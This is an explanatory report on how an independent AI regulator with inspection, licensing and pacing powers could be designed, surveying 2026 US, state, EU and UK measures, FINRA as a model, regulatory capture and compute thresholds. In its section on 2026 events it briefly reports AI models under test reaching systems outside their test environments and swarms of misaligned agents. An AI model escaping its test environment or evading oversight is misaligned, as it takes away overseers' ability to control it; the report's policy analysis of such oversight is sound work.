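# Independent AI regulators with inspection powers: how to design one and how it could pace new releases

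## What such a regulator would do, and which of its powers exist today

An independent AI regulator with inspection powers is a proposed public or publicly supervised body that could examine and test the most capable AI models, decide whether their developers may release them, and set a common pace for competing developers. No country has one. A US executive order, laws in three American states and the European Union's AI Act each provide some of the powers it would need. The British government runs a respected testing institute, but it has no legal powers.

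The regulator would oversee frontier developers and the frontier models they train, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly in the lead and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as also building such models. Like a nuclear inspectorate, the regulator would therefore deal with a small number of very large firms.

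### How a frontier model comes into being

To train a model, a developer uses computers to process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, until it predicts that data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse some requests. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, to decide which models to cover, because a company can estimate that number before it knows much else about the model.

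The model's capabilities are harder to foresee. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper, argues for regulation partly on the grounds that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and developers can miss them. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's employees use the model to write code and do research, including research on the next model. This stage gets less public attention than release and arguably deserves more. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites evidence that models in internal use can cross dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them.

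Most developers then release a model by selling access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. They can watch for misuse, tighten the rules or switch the model off. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, and nobody can undo that. Either way, what the model can do keeps changing after release, because developers update it and connect it to new tools, and users find ways to get more out of the same weights. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears.

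A regulator could step in at any of these stages. Before training, officials can demand notice of a planned run and a safety plan, but they have no model to examine. During internal deployment, they can test the model while few people have access to it, but the company may already be using it to build its successor. Just before release, they have better evidence and can still prevent public harm. After release, they can learn from actual use, but this may come too late to help if the model is open-weight.

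At every stage, much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can break into a practice computer network. They might run the test with the safeguards off, to see what a thief who stole the weights would gain, and again with them on, to see what an ordinary customer could get.

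Neither result settles whether the model is safe enough. To address that question, a developer can write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because the same test results might justify access for a few hundred employees but not a public download.

### The jobs of a safety regulator

Regulators of reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks have broadly similar jobs. They set standards, and many issue licences that a company needs before it can run a reactor or sell a new drug. They inspect sites and records, and some keep inspectors permanently on the premises, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. They carry out tests, or require the company to do so and check the results. They enforce the rules with orders and fines and, as a last resort, by taking the licence away. Somebody also has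 to investigate accidents, so that one operator's failure changes practice at all the others. In American aviation a separate board does this, which leaves it free to criticise the regulator.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues applied most of this list to AI. They asked for a process that sets safety standards, registration and reporting rules that let officials see what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. They left open whether compliance should rest on a supervisor who can find and punish violations or on a licence for deployment and possibly for development too. Decisions on a particular model could range from unrestricted release to no release, and they expected many models to fall in between and be released with added safeguards.

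ARI gives a good reason for wanting both inspection and testing. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and that its developer did nothing about it. Inspectors who examine the developer's practices can also find that it never ran the tests it had promised.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast developers build or release more capable models. Regulators in other industries hardly ever do this. An aviation authority checks whether a new aircraft is safe but lets Boeing and Airbus decide how much better the next one should be. One argument for treating AI differently is that a company slowing down alone, to test more or to fix a problem, risks losing customers and staff to rivals, so all the companies may move faster than any of them would choose. Another is that if models improve faster than evaluators can devise tests for them, each approval gives less assurance of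 safety than the one before.

Pacing can also be separated from licensing. A regulator with power only over releases could refuse a model while its developer went on training stronger ones for internal use. A pace limit could hold back a model even if nobody had found a fault in it, which would be much harder to justify to its owner. Anderljung and colleagues came close to this idea when they listed avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations among the stricter standards that frontier AI might come to need. That standard would limit how much each developer could advance at a time, but a common pace would also require coordination among developers.

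### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Over the following months Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models being tested had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four at Anthropic. A September legal briefing on Mondaq also cites the Hugging Face incident, which drew public attention to the danger of swarms of misaligned agents, and early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario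 Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that the issues had moved "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks".

### The powers that exist in December 2026

President Trump signed the main federal measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and works with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. It also gives the government access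 for up to 30 days before the release to those partners, not before the public release. Section 3 does not allow the order to be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

The framework is also narrow because a model qualifies on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside it. Its backers also didn't want it to slow developers down. An earlier draft provided for 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, who called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could comply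 without delaying releases.

In practice, the government has been harsher than the text suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress concludes that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system. The think tank is a committed opponent of this administration, but ARI similarly complains that officials regularly prevent releases on criteria they have not specified. Outsiders can't check because the White House has not published the framework, which officials finalized in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders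 could not answer, including which models the framework covers.

State law, by contrast, sets public rules but gives little power over models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that fail to comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies some means of checking their claims. The paper presents this as only a first step, and as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

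New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The important difference is that a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will receive the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. Officials could therefore make the duties more detailed without going back to the legislature. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

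The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers of any of these bodies. Under the AI Act of 2024, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or there are signs of a serious, EU-wide risk. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can impose fines. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these provisions. But a provider does not need the Office's approval before putting a model on the market.

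The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release only when their developers agree. This is a weakness because a developer can choose not to submit a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. Mondaq's briefing calls this a first for a major model. A parliamentary committee has since recommended giving the institute a statutory basis.

| Body or law | Can it compel access? | Does it test models? | Can it block a release? | Can it set a pace? |
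|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework (June 2026 order) | No; developers opt in, for up to 30 days | Yes, for cyber capabilities | Not under the order; the Commerce Department has used export controls | No |
| California, SB 53 | To reports, not to models | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | To reports, not to models | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Through independent audits, yearly from 2028 | No | No | No |
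| EU AI Office | Yes: documents and, under conditions, the model | Yes | Not in advance; it can order restriction, withdrawal or recall | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No |

### The White House Accord

The newest American instrument adds nothing to the table, because it is a promise by companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'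 accord*. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces the four layers of control to which each company agreed:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
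3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

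The weakest part is probably the auditor's task, which is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", because the company decides what is intended. ARI distinguishes between whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough, and under the accord, an outsider assesses only something like the first. An auditor could truthfully pass a company whose controls work perfectly as intended but are too weak.

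After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that January date. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but has not named any members or explained how it would work.

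## Choosing the legal form, the funding and the staff

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Most of the other proposals of 2026 would have a shared body do the checking. The heads of the leading developers broadly accept that Washington should back such a body, and TechCentral reported in July that they disagreed mainly about who should hold the authority. The regulator's legal form determines who holds it, who can dismiss the regulator's leaders, where its money comes from and what it can pay its staff.

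### The designs on offer

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a "standards body" modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Frontier developers would fund the body. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The requirement would also apply to foreign and open-weight models, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

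Much depends on that move from voluntary to compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said in TechCentral that comparable international bodies in finance had worked because firms and countries that ignored them faced real consequences. Without such consequences, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis left open how the rule would be enforced, and the developers who fund the voluntary stage would have little reason to end it quickly.

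Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, helped develop a similar plan, which had reached the White House chief of staff by July. A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal described an independent body that would report to the SEC and let Wall Street and Silicon Valley set safety standards together. The banks were worried about cyberattacks, and the developers wanted an end to improvised interventions like June's export controls. The plan left open which tests the body would run, who would pay and what the SEC would do. The SEC's undefined role is awkward because its powers come from securities law, which doesn't set safety requirements for AI models.

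Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June falls between his position and Hassabis's. It would make evaluation before release compulsory and give the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan's line-by-line commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws at once, as OpenAI proposes, while the evaluation methods and auditors meant to replace them would take years to build.

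Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a new commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). It would have five members and a chair because, he argues, a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head. The commission could investigate, demand regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open two of the biggest choices, whether AI companies should fund the commission and whether it should license anything.

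The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the only one of these designs that has become a bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with co-sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It divides the work as follows:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, keeps a register of large developers, receives incident reports and licenses private "independent verification organizations".
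- These verifiers assess the very largest developers and report at least every six months, on internal deployment as well as on released models.
- The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who opt in, go to court for penalties.

Nobody in this scheme reviews a model before release. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a statement. The register would therefore work more like a register of companies than a licensing system.

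Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary alone decides whether to restrict a model, after consulting the Under Secretary. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a fresh finding. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This responds to a complaint from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that June's intervention against Anthropic had turned export controls into a standing tool against any inconvenient company. Hassabis's plan would leave officials free to use export controls this way. The FRONTIER Act would only partly prevent it, because an official could probably still use them by giving a different reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners.

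In Britain the obvious route is to build on the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. A statute could do both without giving the institute any say over releases. Compulsory access alone would stop developers from withholding a model from the institute, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

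| Design | Who runs it | Who pays | Must developers submit models? | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A private board with an independent majority | Frontier developers | Not at first; later, to enter the US market | The body, once its tests are compulsory |
| Treasury-backed plan | A body reporting to the SEC | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Amodei's FAA-style agency | Federal officials | Congress, or fees that it authorises | Yes | The agency |
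| Sunstein's commission | Five commissioners | Possibly AI companies | Reports, yes; licensing left open | The commission, in emergencies |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department and licensed private verifiers | Developers pay verifiers and a registration fee | No, but the largest must admit a verifier | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with private auditors | Congress for CAISI; developers for audits | Yes | Nobody at the evaluation stage |
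| UK institute with a statute | A public body | Taxpayers | Yes, if Parliament says so | Depends on the statute |

None of these bodies exists in December 2026. Hassabis wanted his running before the end of the year, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). In October Trump ruled out federal AI regulation (El Cronista, *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*). He did set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. It has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says it is considering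 compulsory incident reporting. Clayton has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the banks, so if this administration builds anything, it will probably look like financial regulation.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may go on without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She would have to reintroduce the bill anyway, because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, a 4 December Associated Press report carried by WPXI, found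 no clear consensus on which ideas could pass. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of its own leaked draft bill, which would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models.

### How FINRA works, and what would carry over

In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and police their own members. FINRA, which took its present form in a 2007 merger, is one of these associations. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join, and more than 3,000 belong. They pay fees that depend on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms most often and visit others after a complaint or a warning sign. If they find a serious violation, FINRA's lawyers bring a case before a hearing panel that normally includes people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled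 firm can no longer do business with the public. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and inspects its work.

So government plays a large part in this "self-regulation". Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as its own rules, and that it rests on nearly a century of securities law. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, takes the same view in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026). Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, goes further and sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it.

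The courts have also made government supervision legally necessary. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a broker called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not constitutionally wield such power on its own. Hassabis's standards body would face the same objection the first time it kept a model off the market. A federal agency would have to be able to review its decisions, and nobody has yet made a convincing case for which agency that should be.

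Several of FINRA's features would suit frontier AI. Compulsory membership is the main one, because a developer that had to belong to sell its products could not quit to avoid an unwelcome test. Setting fees by formula would keep any company from negotiating its fees. A private body can also pay staff more than the civil service does.

FINRA's governance would fit an AI regulator less well. No single broker matters much to FINRA's budget, but if an AI regulator had five or six members, each developer might supply a fifth of the money. The threat to expel a developer would not be very believable, because thousands of other businesses rely on its models. A stockbroker on a hearing panel seldom competes directly with the accused firm, whereas a panel member from Google would be judging OpenAI. FINRA also admits firms and registers brokers but does not safety-test each new product before sale,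 so it offers little guidance on the hardest part of an AI regulator's job.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would produce such findings routinely, which would make it a prime target for foreign spies. The article also doubts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. FINRA's rules give public governors more seats than industry ones, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

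### What remains of independence in law

An American regulator is legally independent when the president can't dismiss its heads over a disagreement. Congress traditionally gave commissioners fixed, staggered terms and let the president remove them only "for cause", meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on removal for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

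The Supreme Court has since withdrawn most of the protection it once allowed agency heads against dismissal by the president. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the protection for the single director who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions, including Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in June 2026 the Court ended removal protection for the heads of such agencies. Sunstein sees an exception for the Federal Reserve Board and possibly a few others. He thinks Congress probably could not create an independent AI commission, though he does not rule it out.

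As a fallback, Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for cause. He says no court would enforce the promise, but he thinks it could still be important. It would at least make a dismissal politically damaging. The damage would be smallest when protection matters most, though, because a president who wants a dangerous model released quickly, or a rival's model held back, will usually have a popular reason to offer. The promise also wouldn't bind the next president.

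Congress can also create the body by statute, which would protect it better than an executive order. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, existed only under an executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 in the middle of an inquiry. Congress can regulate how decisions are made, too. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons for a final emergency order, notice to congressional committees within three days, and a hearing at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. Rules like these make it harder to block a model for political reasons. They don't help if the Secretary prefers to leave a dangerous model alone, because the bill provides only that he "may" issue an order.

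A private body partly avoids the problem because the president does not appoint its board. But the *Alpine* decision suggests that such a body would need closer supervision by the SEC or another agency, and the president can now dismiss the leaders of those agencies. Closer supervision makes the body easier to defend in court, but it also gives the White House more influence over it.

### Separating the regulator from the promoter

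Congress has more freedom to choose which department a regulator belongs to. Two American cases suggest that it should not choose a department whose success depends on the industry's growth.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own staff, were accusing it of playing down safety questions, particularly about the emergency cooling systems that keep a damaged reactor from melting. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy. The split did not change habits immediately, because much of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found traces of the old promotional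 attitude in the NRC's work.

The Minerals Management Service had an even plainer conflict of interest. It leased tracts of seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. Investigators had already found that staff in some of its offices had accepted gifts from the companies they dealt with when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Interior Department then split the service into an office for revenue, a bureau for leasing and another bureau for safety.

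In both cases the government acted only after the public had lost confidence in the old body. The leading proposals for AI would start with a similar conflict. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and would hold nearly all the federal powers under the FRONTIER Act, also promotes American technology exports. The British institute belongs to a ministry whose job includes growing the country's AI industry, and the EU AI Office has units that support AI innovation. Housing a regulator in such a body has practical advantages, since the body already has the contacts and some of the experts. If legislators accept that trade-off at the start, they would do well to give the safety staff their own head and budget, which would also make a later split easier.

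### Money, people and computing power

The public bodies that work on frontier AI are far smaller than established regulators. The NRC had a budget of about $940 million and roughly 2,800 staff in 2025, and by law it recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. FINRA employs around 4,000 people and spends more than $1 billion a year. By comparison, the UK institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The European Commission said that year that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, only some of whom work on general-purpose models. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

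A frontier regulator would need fewer people than the NRC because it would oversee fewer sites. Suppose it had 500 staff, at a full cost of $400,000 each per year, and spent the same total on computing and secure buildings. It would then cost $400 million a year. In August, Anthropic alone was on course for annual revenue of $65 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The regulator would cost about 0.6% of that. These numbers are only illustrative, but the industry could afford the regulator even if it needed several times as many staff.

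If each developer pays the organisation that judges it, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. Pooling the fees avoids most of this problem. Every developer pays into one fund according to a formula, such as a share of revenue or of spending on training, and the regulator assigns the evaluators. The Council would go further and fund the standards entirely from outside the industry, leaving developers to pay for shared testing tools.

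Drug regulation illustrates a subtler risk of industry fees. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which used them to hire reviewers and cut waiting times. In return, the agency accepts performance goals that it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Critics say this teaches the agency to treat companies as customers. An annual levy would be safer than a fee per model because the regulator's income wouldn't depend on how many models companies submitted.

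The FRONTIER Act does little of this. Its fee covers only the cost of the register, and the bill appropriates no money, so the Under Secretary would need to ask Congress every year for the funds to license verifiers and read their reports. The bill also relies on verifiers that may not exist yet. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that because no independent private market for such assurance has developed, the government must do the work first and hand it over gradually, if at all. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new profession of private assessors.

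Qualified staff are harder to find than money, because most people who know how to test a frontier model work for a frontier developer. The standard US civil service scale stops a little under $200,000 a year, far below what those companies pay senior researchers. The UK institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 in 2025. Congress has let the SEC and the Federal Reserve set higher pay than other agencies, and it could do the same for an AI regulator. That won't close the pay gap, but the UK institute has recruited people from leading developers by offering interesting work, early access to models and a sense of public purpose.

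Inspectors will want jobs after they leave the regulator, and the obvious employers are the companies they used to inspect. Under US banking law, a senior examiner who has been responsible for a particular bank may not work for it until a year after leaving government. AI inspectors could have a similar rule for the developer they covered. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would be simpler but would probably do more harm, because there are so few frontier developers that recruits would in effect have to give up their careers for a year or two. The regulator could soften even the narrower rule by paying former inspectors while they wait.

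The regulator also needs computing power. Testers may have to run a model many thousands of times, and the newest models are expensive to run. The UK institute can use publicly funded supercomputers, while Hassabis would have developers pay for the computing power. A regulator could also test on the developers' own machines, which saves money and keeps the model weights in one place, but it would then depend on the company for capacity in the busy weeks before a launch. Reserving capacity for the regulator by law would remove the company's leverage. Classified tests also need secure machines and staff with security clearances, and Khan warns that agencies do not yet have workable arrangements for sharing classified material with each other.

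### Would the industry capture it?

Regulatory capture is the most serious general objection to these designs. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this objection in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a lot of money to a few firms, so they lobby hard for it, but it costs each customer too little to fight over. Established firms especially want the state to control the entry of new rivals.

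David Sacks, the former White House adviser, makes this charge against Anthropic. According to Kahn, Sacks says the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and open-weight models. He calls the result a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He argues that models would wait in line for approval, while China would not accept the same constraints.

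Amodei replies that it depends on what the regulation contains. He says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, with exemptions for developers below a certain revenue or training cost. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act requires audits only once a developer and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he grants that big chains find such rules easier to follow. Kahn also notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, which is true but only weakly relevant, since a labelling rule doesn't delay a launch.

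Exemptions do not solve the problem. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to enter the frontier tier. For a company that has already spent a billion dollars on training, the cost of an audit is small, but a wait of several months could be fatal, so delay is the stronger part of Sacks's argument. OpenAI proposes a deadline after which the developer may go ahead, even if the check is unfinished. Hiring enough staff, paid for by the pooled fee, would shorten the wait and keep the check.

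Capture is a stronger objection to pacing AI developers than to testing their models, and the history of American aviation helps show why. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airlines' routes and fares, and in forty years it did not admit a single new major carrier, which makes it one of the best examples of the capture Stigler described. Congress began dismantling those controls in 1978 but kept the safety rules, which the FAA enforces. A release review resembles the FAA's work, but a common pace for all developers is uncomfortably close to the Board's, because officials would be limiting how far each competitor could advance, and whoever was ahead when the limit came in might stay there.

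Capture can also happen when no company is trying to keep competitors out. Officials who depend on developers for their information and their next jobs may come to see risks as the developers do. Khan notes that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. As a defence, Khan suggests the usual American rulemaking process, in which the regulator publishes a draft, takes comments from everyone and gives reasons for each change. ARI goes further, arguing that developers should advise on the standards but not set them, because over the past two years each of the three leading companies has retreated from its own safety commitments or found a way around them.

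The government can also capture a regulator, and TechCentral found it unclear what would stop Hassabis's body from becoming a tool of the Trump administration. A federal agency keeps developers off the board, but the president can dismiss its leaders. A private body's leaders are better protected from dismissal, but developers can sit on its board. The agency's weakness is probably easier to accept if the law requires it to publish its findings before anyone can overrule them, because a president who overrules the experts would then have to do so publicly.

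## Deciding which developers, models and stages are covered

The law's scope determines whether a start-up would ever wait in the queue that Sacks describes. Legislators can define that scope by the computing power used to build a model, the size of the company that trained it, or what the model can do. They also have to decide when the duties begin.

All three approaches put the duties on developers and place few on users. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if models must resist users' attempts to bypass their safeguards through prompts, it is more practical for the British government to require this of the few companies that can do it than of thousands of businesses that can't. New York also doesn't count a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

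### Calculating training compute

To estimate training compute, a developer can use a common rule of thumb from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (or weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes in training. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

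Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 in American laws. The guidelines also allow training compute to be calculated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By this method, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take about eight weeks to train the example model.

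The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only part of the network. Suppose the example model had a trillion parameters in total but used only 200 billion for any one token. Putting the total into the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the model had crossed the American line too. The Commission's formula does use the total, but the guidelines offer it only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

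Developers also need to know which computing to count. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even data the developer throws away. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. It accepts estimates within 30%. That margin makes no difference to the example, but it could matter for a model that its developer puts at 9 × 10^24 operations.

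### The thresholds in current laws and proposals

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of the company | Who can move the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | No test | The Commission, in either direction; it can also add single models |
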